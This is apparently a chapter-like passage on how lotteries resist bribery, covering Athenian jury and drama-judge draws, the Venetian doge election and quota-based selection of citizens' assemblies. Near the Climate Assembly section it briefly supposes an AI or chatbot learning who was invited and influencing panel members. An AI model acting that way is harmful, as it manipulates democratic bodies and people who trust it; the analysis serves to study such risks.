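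Chapter 49 concerns the Council, a body of 500 that prepared much of the city's business. The Council used to decide on plans for public buildings and on the contract for making the robe of Athena. People thought it was playing favourites, so the city gave these decisions to a jury chosen by lot.

The Council's members were also chosen by lot, but they served for a year and so had the weaknesses of any standing panel, while a jury broke up at the end of the day. Aristotle doesn't draw this contrast and mentions only favouritism. Of the Athenian cases, this one most resembles the proposal for AI, because the jury was judging a piece of work and not an offence. The resemblance is complete only if the builders submitted their plans before the draw, which is likely but not certain.

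### Lots before and after the play

Playwrights and choruses competed for prizes at the festivals of Dionysus, and the judging involved drawing lots both before and after the performances. No full ancient description survives, so historians piece the procedure together from passing remarks, and some parts are much better attested than others.

The first stage of choosing the judges is fairly well established. The Council approved several names from each tribe, and officials put them in ten jars, one per tribe. In the theatre, the archon, the magistrate in charge of the festival, drew one name from each jar to select ten judges. Sommerstein (2013) points out in *The Dionysia Drama Contest* that they were ordinary citizens with no special expertise.

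The evidence for the jars is a speech that Isocrates wrote in the 390s BC for a man suing the banker Pasion. The speaker accuses Pythodorus, an associate of Pasion, of opening the jars and removing judges' names that the Council had put in. The Council's presiding committee had marked the jars, the sponsors of the choruses had added their own seals, and the city's treasurers were guarding the jars on the Acropolis. The speaker says Pythodorus risked his life for a small profit.

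*Judging Athenian Dramatic Competitions* (Marshall and van Willigenburg, 2004) concludes from this remark that tampering with the jars was a capital offence. A litigant tells the story to attack his opponent's friend and to make a lesser fraud, the forging of a document, sound plausible. The story still suggests that once the lottery was secure, the obvious way to influence the judging was to change which names were in the jars.

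The archon could also bypass the jars. According to Plutarch, who wrote more than five centuries later, the archon did this in 468 BC, when he had the ten generals judge the tragedies in place of the usual judges.

After the draw, everyone knew who the judges were. They swore an oath to be impartial and sat in the front row, with thousands of noisy spectators behind them. Aristophanes' choruses jokingly offer them bribes and threaten them, but Demosthenes was serious when he accused his enemy Meidias of corrupting the judges of a chorus contest. So the first lot did not protect judges from bribes or threats during the performances, when influencing them would have been most useful.

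A second lot, drawn after the judges had voted, gave some protection. Not all ten votes counted, and a proverb held that victory lay in the lap of five judges. In a speech by Lysias, a man claims that his opponent, while serving as a judge, voted for the speaker's tribe. He can't prove it because the opponent's tablet was not drawn. The speaker adds that his own side had nominated the opponent as a judge. If this was true, the speaker had got a friend into the pool, the first lot had chosen him and he had voted as hoped, but his vote was not counted.

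Accounts of how the votes were counted are conjecture. Maurice Pope suggested in 1986 that the proverb meant five votes out of ten were enough to win. The later writer Lucian mentions "seven or five" judges, and Pope explained the seven by noting that Athens had thirteen tribes in Lucian's day. Marshall and van Willigenburg object that Pope's system gives no clear winner when the votes split 4–3–3 or 4–4–2, which would happen 37.3% of the time if ten judges voted at random among three competitors. Pope's system also, in effect, counts all the votes.

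Their own reconstruction, which Sommerstein considers the best so far, goes like this:

1. Each judge writes the name of one competitor on a tablet.
2. The archon draws five of the ten tablets, and the competitor with the most votes wins.
3. If there is a tie for first place, he draws two more, and after that one at a time until somebody is ahead.
4. Officials destroy or erase the tablets that nobody has read.

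This accounts for both of Lucian's numbers and explains why the archon might draw two extra tablets instead of one. With three competitors, a tie after five votes has to be 2–2–1, and a single extra vote could make it 2–2–2. The first five tablets produce a winner 76% of the time if the ten votes split 5–4–1, but only 52% of the time if they split 4–4–2.

For these steps, direct evidence shows only that judges wrote on tablets and that some tablets went unread. The number five comes from the proverb, and the rest is a guess at rules that would fit the evidence. Sources also show that the contests produced a full ranking. Sommerstein suggests that a single judge ranked the competitors who got no votes.

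If the reconstruction is right, we can calculate how much harder the second lot made it to buy a victory. Suppose only two plays are in contention, a sponsor bribes some of the ten judges, and the rest vote for his rival.

| Judges bought | Chance of winning if all ten votes count | Chance of winning if five votes count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 0% | 26% |
| 5 | tie | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 74% |
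| 7 | 100% | 92% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

To be sure of winning, the sponsor now has to buy eight judges instead of six. Buying four would have been a waste of money under a full count, but now gives him about one chance in four of winning. Even if nobody has bribed anyone, the second lot makes a play that six of the ten judges prefer lose 26% of the time.

No ancient source explains why the Athenians discarded half the votes in the drama contests, though Aristotle does say what the lots in the courts were for. Sommerstein thinks that they probably saw chance as giving the god of the festival a part in the judging, and that it made a narrow defeat easier to bear. Marshall and van Willigenburg also see religious benefits, and add that the lot took the final decision away from corruptible people. Malkin and Blok are sceptical of religious explanations for Greek lotteries in general, and argue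 that the gods presided over most lotteries without deciding the result.

### Whether bribery fell

Nobody can show that the reforms reduced bribery. There are no records of how many jurors took money, only accusations, and the accusations we know of depend on which speeches survived. Comic poets could joke about bribes without bribery being common, as long as their audience found it believable. Kellam Conover, who studied the city's anti-corruption laws, accepts that their effect is impossible to measure. But in the abstract printed in Legal History Blog's *Conover on Political Corruption as Viewed from (Classical) Athens* (2012), he calls them successful in the limited sense that corruption became less disruptive over time.

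Accusations of bribery continued after the lottery moved to the agora. Besides Anytus, Taylor lists a speech by Lysias that accuses a man called Ergokles of trying to bribe a jury. That speech dates from the early 380s, before the move on Carawan's chronology, but in the 340s, decades after it, Aeschines was still speaking of people who bribed the Assembly and the courts. Bribery may have become rarer while people continued to complain about it, or bribers may have found ways round the draw that we don't know about. Even if bribery did decline, the secret ballot and the death penalty might deserve as much credit as the late lot.

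Taylor tested numerically whether the city's lotteries for office were honest by comparing the generals, whom Athens elected, with the treasurers, whom it chose by lot. Of the 111 generals she traced, 41 belonged to demes in or near the city, compared with about 28 expected from those demes' share of the population. Of 250 treasurers, 67 did, compared with 63 expected, a difference that chance easily explains. So well-connected families near the city don't seem to have rigged the lottery in their favour. However, the test would not detect a rural deme selling a place to one of its own members, and it covers officials, not jurors.

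Wealth still gave litigants advantages unrelated to who was on the jury. In the speech *Against Meidias*, Demosthenes complains that the rich can choose when to face a jury, so their crimes are stale by the time of the trial. He adds that they have witnesses and advocates ready, while some of his own witnesses are unwilling to testify.

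## The election of the doge of Venice

The doge was the head of the Venetian state and held office for life. In the early centuries the post passed from father to son six times, and the nobles who ran the city had good reason to stop any one family from securing it again. From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, they chose the doge in ten rounds, five by lottery and five by vote. Like the Athenians, who drew their jurors on the morning of the trial, the Venetians used lotteries to keep people from knowing in advance who would decide. But the forty-one men who finally voted for the doge were not drawn by lot themselves; eleven men who had been drawn by lot elected them.

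### The ten rounds

The procedure began with those members of the Great Council, the assembly of Venetian nobles, who were at least thirty years old.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 men from the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
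| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote by the 41 | The doge | 25 of 41 |

In a voting round, the members of the current group, or college, proposed names and voted for or against each one. They could approve as many as they liked. Anyone with enough approvals joined the next college, and if too few people qualified, the college voted again.

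Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), noticed that every round but the last required approvals from three-quarters of the college, rounded up. With that threshold, two or three small factions can't outvote the largest one by joining forces. The rule seems to extend one from 1178, when the assembly elected four men, who chose forty electors, each with the approval of at least three of the four. The forty then elected the doge. In 1229 they split evenly and had to decide by lot, after which Venice added a forty-first elector.

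The votes gave the nobles' opinions some weight, since a popular man was more likely to win approval. The lots meant that nobody could predict who the forty-one would be and bribe them early. One lottery and one vote would have achieved both, and Mowbray and Gollmann point out that earlier mathematical studies did not explain the other eight rounds.

Part of the reason may be that once a single lottery at the start has named the nine, an interested party knows whom to court, and the nine can fill the next college with their friends. The lottery in round 4 then removes twenty-eight of the forty, so even someone who has seen all forty names doesn't know which twelve will act next.

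Using two lotteries at the start looks redundant, because drawing nine men directly from the council would give everybody the same odds. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that two were used because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn, while thirty are easy. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) reports this as the common view.

### Relatives and outsiders

No family could have two members in the same college, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. This stopped a large family from taking over a college by numbers alone, though a faction could still include members of many families.

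The Venetians also tried to isolate electors. Rando, in *Voces, texerae, manus* (2017), a study of elections in late medieval Venice, counts more than sixty resolutions on electoral procedure between 1259 and 1282, some of them about confinement and secrecy. Elections to ordinary offices took place behind closed doors, and the electors could not contact anyone outside. When a man became an elector in these elections by drawing a golden ball, his relatives had to leave the hall. Histories of the city usually describe the doge's forty-one electors as also being shut in, kept in the palace until they had made their choice.

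Other Italian cities relied on speed. Bologna and Siena required the election to follow immediately after the choice of electors, according to Uckelman and Uckelman's *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections*. Venice could not do this because its procedure took a long time and produced a new set of names at every stage, so confinement mattered more there.

### What it took to buy the dogeship

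The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann were interested in the doge's election because networks of computers sometimes have to elect a leader from among machines that don't trust each other. With simple majority voting, an attacker whose virus infects just over half of the machines is certain to win. Adding chance to the procedure would make the attack fail some of the time.

To calculate the odds, they assume that the nobles form two factions, each with its own candidate, and that nobody changes sides. A faction with enough approvals in a college fills the next one with as many of its own members as it can. If neither has enough, each faction keeps its current share of the next college. They ignore the family rule, because they don't know how large the families were, and they assume that a simple majority of the forty-one elects the doge.

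They put the number of nobles in 1268 at 480 and use that as the electorate. Molinari gives 480 as the size of the Great Council at its foundation in 1172, and says that it later grew to more than two thousand. The odds depend on each faction's share of the council and hardly at all on its total size, but bribing 30% of the council means bribing 144 men if it has 480 members and 600 or more if it has over two thousand.

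On these assumptions, the nine men drawn in round 2 largely settle the election. If seven of them belong to a faction with at least 43 members, that faction will control every later college. It needs 43 members so that it can fill 43 of the 45 places in round 7. That leaves two places for its opponents, so at least nine of the eleven men drawn next will belong to the faction, and nine is the number of approvals needed.

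If neither faction has seven of the nine, the later lotteries affect who wins. A faction with three of the nine wins the election about 20% of the time. With four it wins 39% of the time, with five 61%, and with six 80%.

Mowbray and Gollmann measure a procedure's resilience by asking what share of the electorate an attacker must corrupt to have a given chance of getting his candidate elected. They assume a very large electorate and the worst case for the attacker, in which everyone he has not corrupted works against him. If he has corrupted a share *q*, his chance of winning is

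P(win) = Σ *a*ᵢ × C(9, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(9 − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to 9

Here *i* is the number of corrupted men among the nine, and *a*ᵢ is the chance of winning from there. The value of *a*ᵢ is 0 for two or fewer corrupted men, 0.1955 for three, 0.3929 for four, 0.6071 for five, 0.8045 for six and 1 for seven or more.

If the attacker has corrupted 70% of the nobles, there is a 46.3% chance that at least seven of the nine are his, in which case he has won. There is a 26.7% chance that exactly six are his, and he then wins 80.45% of the time, which adds 21.5 percentage points (0.267 × 0.8045). In the same way, five adds 10.4 points, four adds 2.9 and three adds 0.4. His total chance of winning is 81.5%. The formula is symmetric between the two sides, so an attacker who has corrupted 30% wins the remaining 18.5% of the time.

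The table compares the Venetian procedure with a simple majority vote and with a lottery in which every noble writes a name on a slip and the name on one randomly drawn slip wins.

| Share corrupted | Simple majority | Doge's election | One slip drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 45% | 0% | 42% | 45% |
| 55% | 100% | 58% | 55% |
| 70% | 100% | 81.5% | 70% |
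| 90% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Because of the lots, an attacker who has bought most of the nobles is no longer certain to win, but one who has bought a minority has a chance that he wouldn't have in a simple vote. With two candidates and a procedure that treats them alike, whatever chance the stronger side loses goes to the weaker side, so the lots can't have one effect without the other. Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to stop attackers from gaining small advantages easily or to hinder attackers who can corrupt a large share of the voters.

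The same trade-off appeared with the panel of 101 that judged the bus routes, where a plan with 45% support had a 16% chance of approval. In Venice, a candidate with 45% support had a 42% chance because the outcome depended so heavily on nine men.

Each bribe also gained a candidate with nearly half the council's support less than it would have in a simple majority vote. In a council of 480, a candidate with 216 supporters (45%) would be certain to lose a majority vote, and winning over 25 more men would make him certain to win. In the doge's election, winning over 48 men would raise his chance from about 42% to about 58%, or roughly a third of a percentage point per man.

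Uckelman and Uckelman judge a similar procedure by a stricter standard, certainty of the result. In Vicenza, under a code of 1264, eight electors drawn by lot chose the candidates for four of the twelve seats on the Council of Elders. Uckelman and Uckelman calculate that someone would have had to bribe all but three citizens to be sure of those four seats. But an attacker may be satisfied with good odds. In Venice, Mowbray and Gollmann find that a rival needs at least 21 supporters to have any chance, so a candidate would need about 460 of the 480 nobles to be certain of winning. To win nine times out of ten, he would need only about 370, or 77%.

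A candidate could also promise rewards to his supporters if he won, without knowing who the electors would be. Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that a new doge divides a fixed sum among the other members of his faction, and they ask what size of faction gives each member the best expected payment. Under simple majority voting, the best size is just over half the electorate, because extra supporters only reduce everyone's share. In the lottery with one slip, smaller factions always do better. In the doge's election, the best size is 357 out of 480, about three-quarters, so the lots made it worthwhile to recruit widely.

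With more than two candidates, the outcome depends more on luck. Mowbray and Gollmann simulated an electorate in which every noble had a random list of ten preferred candidates, and each college chose the men whose lists were most like its own. They ran the election 10,000 times with the same lists, so that only the lots differed. In each of three such experiments, the favourite won between 2,000 and 2,500 times and so lost at least three-quarters of the elections. If all 480 nobles had had equal chances, each would have won about 21 times, so the procedure greatly magnified a small initial lead.

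### High thresholds and deadlock

The high thresholds account for much of the minority's chance of winning. Molinari's model reduces the procedure to one lottery and one vote. The lottery draws a college from an assembly with two factions, and a candidate wins if he gets the required number of votes. If neither faction's candidate does, the factions bargain, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the college.

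Suppose that 30% of a large assembly belongs to the minority and the college has nine members. The model gives these results:

| Votes needed | Minority's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 14% |
| 7 of 9 | 22% |
| 9 of 9 | 30% |

The six-vote version resembles the one Venice adopted for electing magistrates in 1273. Molinari proves that, in general, the minority's chance rises with the threshold and reaches its maximum, the minority's share of the assembly, when the college must be unanimous. The effect of college size is less regular. A tiny minority does better with a small college, because it might not have enough members to matter in a big one, but a minority close to half can do better with a larger college if the threshold is high.

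In the bus example, raising the threshold from 51 votes to 61 made approval harder to get, because falling short counted as rejecting the routes. Venice had to have a doge, so a college that fell short had to keep negotiating, which helped the weaker side. The effect of a high threshold depends on what happens when nobody reaches it.

A high threshold without a lottery creates a different problem. If the whole assembly votes and four-fifths must agree, a minority of 19% can be ignored, while one of 21% can block the decision and has a 21% chance of getting its way. An attacker with just under 20% of the votes would pay a great deal for a few more. Molinari argues that drawing the college by lot smooths out this jump and may reduce the incentive to buy people's allegiance.

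Negotiation also has drawbacks. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a minority with 138 supporters out of 480, about 29%, was more likely than not to reach a point where the majority had to bargain with it. The minority could then hold up the election for as long as it liked. No doge's election ever stalled in this way, but Molinari warns that such rules could lead to civil war in a city with fiercer rivalries between clans, and contrasts Venice with Genoa.

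Drawing lots could not prevent tactical voting among the final forty-one electors. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, rose from 17 approvals in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth, which made him doge. People claimed that his supporters had voted for a man nobody wanted in the earlier ballots, which enticed others to back Foscari, and had then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves. This could work because the electors probably still voted on the candidates one after another. Venice later had the electors vote on all the candidates at the same time, which removes the reason for such tactics.

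### The boy who drew the lots

At first an appointed noble drew the lots. According to Mowbray and Gollmann, Venice gave the job to a boy in 1328, presumably because a noble might cheat. On election day the youngest member of the doge's inner council went to pray in St Mark's Basilica, then took the first boy he saw. This boy, the *balotino*, drew the balls from the urn.

Rando dates the practice earlier, saying that a boy already drew the lots in 1268. The sources agree that the boy was a chance passer-by. Rando links the use of a boy to an older belief in the innocence of children, who had sometimes taken part in choosing bishops.

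Mowbray and Gollmann think this was the easiest place to attack the procedure. Everyone knew where and when the councillor would look for a boy, so a faction could train one to draw in its favour and make sure he was standing in the right place.

A faction with 30% of the council would have about nine men among the thirty drawn in round 1. If the boy then got seven of them into the college of nine, the faction would be certain to win, compared with an 18.5% chance under an honest draw. To get the same result by bribing voters, the faction would have to bribe hundreds of men. As a defence, Mowbray and Gollmann suggest choosing the meeting place at the last minute, with several nobles involved in the choice, and letting nobles object to a boy who seemed biased.

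Boys who drew lots in other Venetian elections caused scandals, though this report has no record of anyone planting a boy at a doge's election. Rando writes that in the fifteenth century, Venetians came to think the boys' innocence made them easy to corrupt, because a child might not understand what he was doing. They replaced the boys with older adolescents.

### Complexity for show

Historians have often supposed that the procedure was made complicated to prevent corruption. Uckelman and Uckelman quote A. M. Wolfson, who wrote in 1899 that the idea seems to have been a system so complicated "that all possibility of corruption should be eliminated".

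Mowbray and Gollmann's calculations count against this. They designed a seven-round version that alternates lotteries for nine men with elections of forty-five. Compared with the original ten rounds, it changes a minority candidate's chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the size of his faction, so three of the rounds did almost nothing to make bribery harder. Adding two rounds to the original ten would also make very little difference.

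They suggest that the complexity worked partly as "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public actions that make people feel safer without making them safer. This may have been valuable in Venice, because the nobles spent days in a solemn ritual, showing each other that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result. Other Italian cities had suffered badly from feuds between noble families. The ritual may also have reassured Venice's trading partners. Processions and parties followed the election. A sixteenth-century engraving of the Palm Sunday parade shows the *balotino* in what looks like a special costume, next to the Grand Chancellor.

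This is a hypothesis about motives, and nobody in 1268 could have calculated the odds. The Venetians may have added rounds by trial and error. The longer procedure could also have had a practical use, because nobles had time between rounds to reconsider or to form an alliance behind their second choice. The model leaves this out because it assumes that nobody changes sides.

### Canvassing and votes for sale

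Venetian law required nobles to vote for the worthiest candidate and banned campaigning, but they campaigned anyway and called it *broglio*. *The language of the "Broglio" between official discourse and informal practices* (Harivel, 2017) lists the offences the word covered, which included asking for votes, exchanging them and thanking one's electors.

Much of what historians know about this comes from the diaries of Marin Sanudo, a noble who recorded the city's politics from 1496 to 1533. Robert Finlay used them for *Politics in Renaissance Venice* (1980). The London Review of Books' review of the book describes the *broglio*, a daily gathering on Piazza San Marco where powerful nobles courted poorer ones for their votes. Some of the poorer nobles sold theirs. People called one such group the "Switzers", after the Swiss mercenaries. In the council hall, their leaders tipped their hats for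 a man who should win and tugged their beards for one who should lose.

The Switzers' vote-selling shows what happened when only part of a procedure used the lot. They sold votes in the Great Council, which filled hundreds of ordinary offices, so this is not evidence that anyone bought the dogeship. In Rando's account of fourteenth-century elections to ordinary offices, a lottery chose committees of nine men, another lottery decided the order in which they could nominate candidates, and a nominee needed the votes of two-thirds of his committee. The whole Great Council then voted on the nominees. The lot protected the nominations, but everyone knew who would be voting in the council, and the same men voted repeatedly. That made it worth building up a group of loyal or paid voters.

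The nominations were not entirely safe either. The right to nominate first was valuable because the first nominator had the best office to offer, and Rando notes that nobles bargained over this right and traded it. They did this after the draw, when the holder's name was known. Venice responded in the fifteenth century by also drawing lots for the officials who supervised the voting and by using random checks to look for bribery.

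Candidates for doge could not know which nobles would end up among the forty-one electors, so they had to appeal to everyone who might. Nobles liked their doges old, and the average age at election between 1400 and 1600 was 72. In 1618, a candidate of 63 walked with a stoop in the weeks before the election, apparently hoping to look older.

### Who was in the pool

The lots also had no effect on who belonged to the Great Council, where membership was largely hereditary after 1297. Mowbray and Gollmann count 75 doges elected under the procedure, with only 44 surnames among them. Seventy of the doges came from families that already had a seat in 1297. This need not mean anyone cheated, because the doge had to pay state expenses out of his own pocket, which must have discouraged many nobles from seeking the post.

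Genoa tried to remove factions from its politics in 1528 by drawing the 400 members of its great council by lot. The city sorted its nobles into 28 artificial clans, put each clan's names in a separate bag, and drew about the same number from each. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the procedure using the actual membership of the nobility that year. Although the older families made up nearly half of the nobles, the newer ones had more than a 90% chance of winning a majority in the council. A lottery for 400 seats reproduces a modest majority in the pool almost every time, and the newer nobles could then have used their majority to keep the older ones out of the highest offices. Within a few years the two sides went back to sharing those offices by an unwritten rule.

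Florence also drew names from bags, but a long time could pass between filling a bag and drawing from it. Every few years, a committee voted on which citizens were fit for the highest offices. Officials put the approved names into bags, and every two months the city drew a new government from them. Someone who wanted friends in office could therefore influence the committee or the officials who looked after the bags, with no need to tamper with the draw or bribe the men it picked.

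The Medici did this after Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434. The officials in charge of the bags, the *accoppiatori*, were allies of the family, and for long periods they put in only a few names for each draw, all of them men they trusted. The city still chose its government by lot, but only from those men.

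## Recruiting a modern citizens' assembly

Organisers of modern citizens' assemblies invite thousands of people at random, rather than starting from a list of approved citizens as Florence did. Those who accept become the pool, and a second lottery picks the panel from it, within quotas that keep the panel roughly in line with the population. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, counted more than 40 organisations running such panels in over 25 countries.

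Most people decline the invitation, so the pool for the final draw is tiny compared with the population. Anyone who wants to influence the panel therefore has a much smaller group to target well before that draw.

### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

In June 2019 the UK committed to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to consider how to meet that target. From 6 November 2019, the assembly sent letters to 30,000 addresses. It picked 80% at random from the Royal Mail's address list and 20% at random from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply.

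Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at an address that received an invitation could volunteer for Climate Assembly UK, apart from members of parliament, their staff, councillors and paid employees of political parties. The assembly received 1,748 positive replies, a response rate of 5.8%, which is normal for Britain. Each volunteer answered questions about seven characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether they lived in a town or the country, and how worried they were about climate change. A computer then chose 110 people to match the population on all seven, with no more than one from any household. Of these, 108 attended the first meeting, in Birmingham in late January 2020.

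The table shows how quickly the target shrank. The first row uses a rough figure for the UK's population aged 16 or over.

| Point in the process | Who could still get a seat | Average chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letters | About 54 million residents | 1 in 490,000 per person |
| After the letters | 30,000 addresses | 1 in 273 per address |
| After the replies | 1,748 volunteers | 1 in 16 per volunteer |
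| After the draw | 110 people | Nearly certain |

So most of the dilution seen in the bus example had disappeared before the computer ran. If an AI had acted before November 2019, there would have been 54 million possible panel members. If it had acted in December and known who had volunteered, there would have been 1,748, about as many as in the small pool in the earlier example.

An outsider would have needed the organisers' files, or volunteers who talked, to use the middle rows of the table. People do talk about an unusual letter, and one member said he felt as if he had won the lottery when his arrived. A chatbot with millions of users might learn of many invitations just because people ask it whether their letter is genuine. Keeping the list of volunteers confidential would not prevent that.

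In some countries, the pool of possible panel members narrows even earlier. German towns keep their own registers of residents, and organisers can only deal with a limited number of towns. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues develop ways to choose the towns so that every resident still starts with an equal chance of selection. But once the towns are known, a local campaign there is far more effective than the same campaign elsewhere.

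A movement could also exploit the low response rate, without needing any names, by asking its supporters to say yes if a letter comes. Suppose that 2% of households support it and that each of them produces a volunteer, while other households respond at the usual 5.8%. Of 30,000 letters, 600 would go to supporters, and the other 29,400 would bring in about 1,710 volunteers. The movement would then make up 26% of the pool. If every volunteer had an equal chance of selection, it could expect about 28 of the 110 seats.

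These figures are invented, and no real movement is that disciplined. A quota on the relevant opinion would also limit the damage, which is one reason to ask volunteers about their views on climate change as well as their age. But organisers have to guess in advance which opinions will matter.

### Why some volunteers have better odds

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give a small example based on the proportions in a real pool. An assembly on climate policy has ten seats. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the first group and eight for the second. But people who care less about the climate rarely volunteer, and only four of the 100 volunteers are from the first group.

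Those four share two seats, so each has a 50% chance. The other 96 share eight seats, so each has about an 8% chance. No algorithm can avoid this, because the quota and the make-up of the pool determine the odds.

Suppose a persuader has seen the list of volunteers and can convert four people. Converting the four less concerned volunteers should yield two of the ten seats, while converting four of the others should yield about 0.33 seats. In a plain lottery without quotas, converting any four volunteers should yield 0.4 seats. A well-informed persuader can therefore use the quota that makes the panel representative to decide whom to cultivate.

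Unequal odds of selection among volunteers help a persuader only if the persuader knows who has volunteered. A less concerned citizen is unlikely to volunteer but likely to get a seat after volunteering, and the two effects cancel out. If a group makes up 20% of the population and holds 20% of the seats, its members have on average the same chance of serving as everyone else.

A volunteer's odds of selection may be easier to guess than they seem. Flanigan and colleagues note that the same groups, such as people with less education, are short of volunteers in assembly after assembly. Someone who hears that a neighbour with no qualifications has volunteered can reasonably guess that the neighbour's odds are well above average.

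### How a selection algorithm picks a panel

If quotas covered only one characteristic, organisers could draw separately from each group. With seven characteristics the groups overlap, so a panel with the right numbers of women and pensioners may still have too few Scots. No known method can always find even one valid panel quickly.

Older algorithms built the panel one person at a time, picking at random at each step from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas impossible to meet. The Sortition Foundation, the British organisation that recruited the climate assembly, used one of these, which researchers call LEGACY. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each of ten real pools. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of being chosen, mostly people whose characteristics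 were all common in the pool.

Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It works like this:

1. Start with some panels that satisfy every quota.
2. Find the fairest way to divide the probability among those panels.
3. Search for another valid panel that would improve fairness the most, and add it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no further panel would help.
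5. Draw one panel at random, using the final probabilities.

The number of possible panels is enormous, but the method needs only a few of them because it measures fairness by each person's overall chance of being selected, regardless of who serves with whom.

In one anonymous pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance of being selected was 6.4%. The selection algorithm LEGACY gave the least favoured volunteer at most a 0.03% chance, while another algorithm, LEXIMIN, gave every volunteer at least 2.6%. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance LEXIMIN gave any volunteer was between 26% and 65% of the pool's average. The Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels by June 2021.

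Fairer odds generally help against a persuader too. The volunteers' chances of selection add up to the number of seats, so an algorithm that leaves some volunteers out gives the others better odds and makes each of them more worth persuading. But LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, and a persuader would target the volunteers most likely to be selected.

### Lying to get a seat

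Volunteers describe themselves, and organisers can't check some of the answers. In the ten-seat example, one of the 96 more concerned volunteers could claim to be less concerned. That volunteer would then be one of five people competing for two seats, and their chance of serving would rise from 8% to 40%. The chance for each honest member of the smaller group would fall from 50% to 40%. There would also be a 40% chance that the more concerned side got nine seats instead of eight.

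A persuader could exploit this without converting anybody, by telling a few supporters among the volunteers which answers are in short supply.

Flanigan and colleagues measure three kinds of damage that volunteers can do by lying about themselves. Liars can raise the chance that one of them is selected, lower an honest volunteer's chance, or take seats that belong to another group. Each measure is the most that a given number of liars could achieve if they knew the selection algorithm and the whole pool. That assumption is pessimistic, but a careful liar could learn a good deal from census figures and the make-up of past pools.

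They prove that LEXIMIN can fail badly on the first and third measures, however large the pool. Their proof uses a case with two yes-or-no characteristics, for example concern about the climate and distrust of parliament. The panel must be half concerned and half distrustful. Most volunteers are concerned and trusting, a few are concerned and distrustful, a few are unconcerned and trusting, and none are unconcerned and distrustful.

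To keep the panel evenly split on both concern and trust, every concerned and trusting member needs an unconcerned and distrustful member on the same panel. The pool has no unconcerned and distrustful volunteers, so the concerned and trusting ones, who make up most of the pool, have no chance of being selected. If one of them pretends to be unconcerned and distrustful, the others can serve, but only on panels that include the liar. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances as far as it can, so it puts the liar on every panel, which takes the liar's chance from zero to certainty.

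An algorithm that keeps the highest chance of selection for any volunteer as low as possible avoids this. The gain from lying then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, and Flanigan and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better in general. But it often gives many volunteers no chance of selection, the unfairness LEXIMIN was meant to fix.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proposes a compromise called Goldilocks. It picks the odds that minimise

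(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The total adds two ratios. The first is the highest chance of selection divided by the average, which penalises chances that are too high. The second is the average divided by the lowest, which penalises chances that are too low. If everyone has the same chance, the total is 2. If the average is 10%, the highest 20% and the lowest 5%, it is 4.

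If *c* of the *n* volunteers coordinate their lies, they can raise one liar's chance of selection by at most the order of √*c*/*n* with Goldilocks, while with LEXIMIN the gain can be of the order of *c*/*n*. If 1% of volunteers lie, a pool ten times as large cuts the Goldilocks limit by about two-thirds and leaves the LEXIMIN figure unchanged.

This result requires each combination of answers in the pool to come from more volunteers than the panel has seats. Real pools fall far short of this once there are six or seven quotas, because hardly any two volunteers give identical answers. The tests on real pools are therefore better evidence. In seven of the nine pools, Goldilocks brought both the highest and the lowest chance of selection within 10% of the best that any algorithm could achieve. In the worst of the nine, LEXIMIN's highest chance was 3.5 times the smallest achievable value, and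 Goldilocks's was 1.38 times that value.

No one seems to have measured how often volunteers lie. Sortition practitioners told the same researchers that some do, mostly about characteristics that are hard to verify. The liars usually claim to belong to a group that is short of volunteers, and they seem to act alone. If assemblies had more power, organised groups could have more reason to lie to get seats.

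### Seats that are certain before the draw

Dowlen defended the lot because it keeps out all reasons, good and bad. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, take this literally and choose with equal probability from all the panels that satisfy the quotas. Their algorithm counts the valid panels and uses the counts to pick one directly, because drawing people at random until a panel met every quota would take far too long. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. One advantage they give is that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe.

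LEXIMIN's panels can be easier to predict than each volunteer's chance of selection suggests. It spreads the probability over few panels, so the same volunteers may always serve together. Suppose 22 people volunteer for a panel of 11, and each has a 50% chance of selection. One lottery tosses a coin between two fixed panels with no members in common, and another picks 11 of the 22 at random. Someone who knows the two fixed panels could win over six members of one and have a majority half the time. In the second lottery, those six would all be on the panel only 0.6% of the time.

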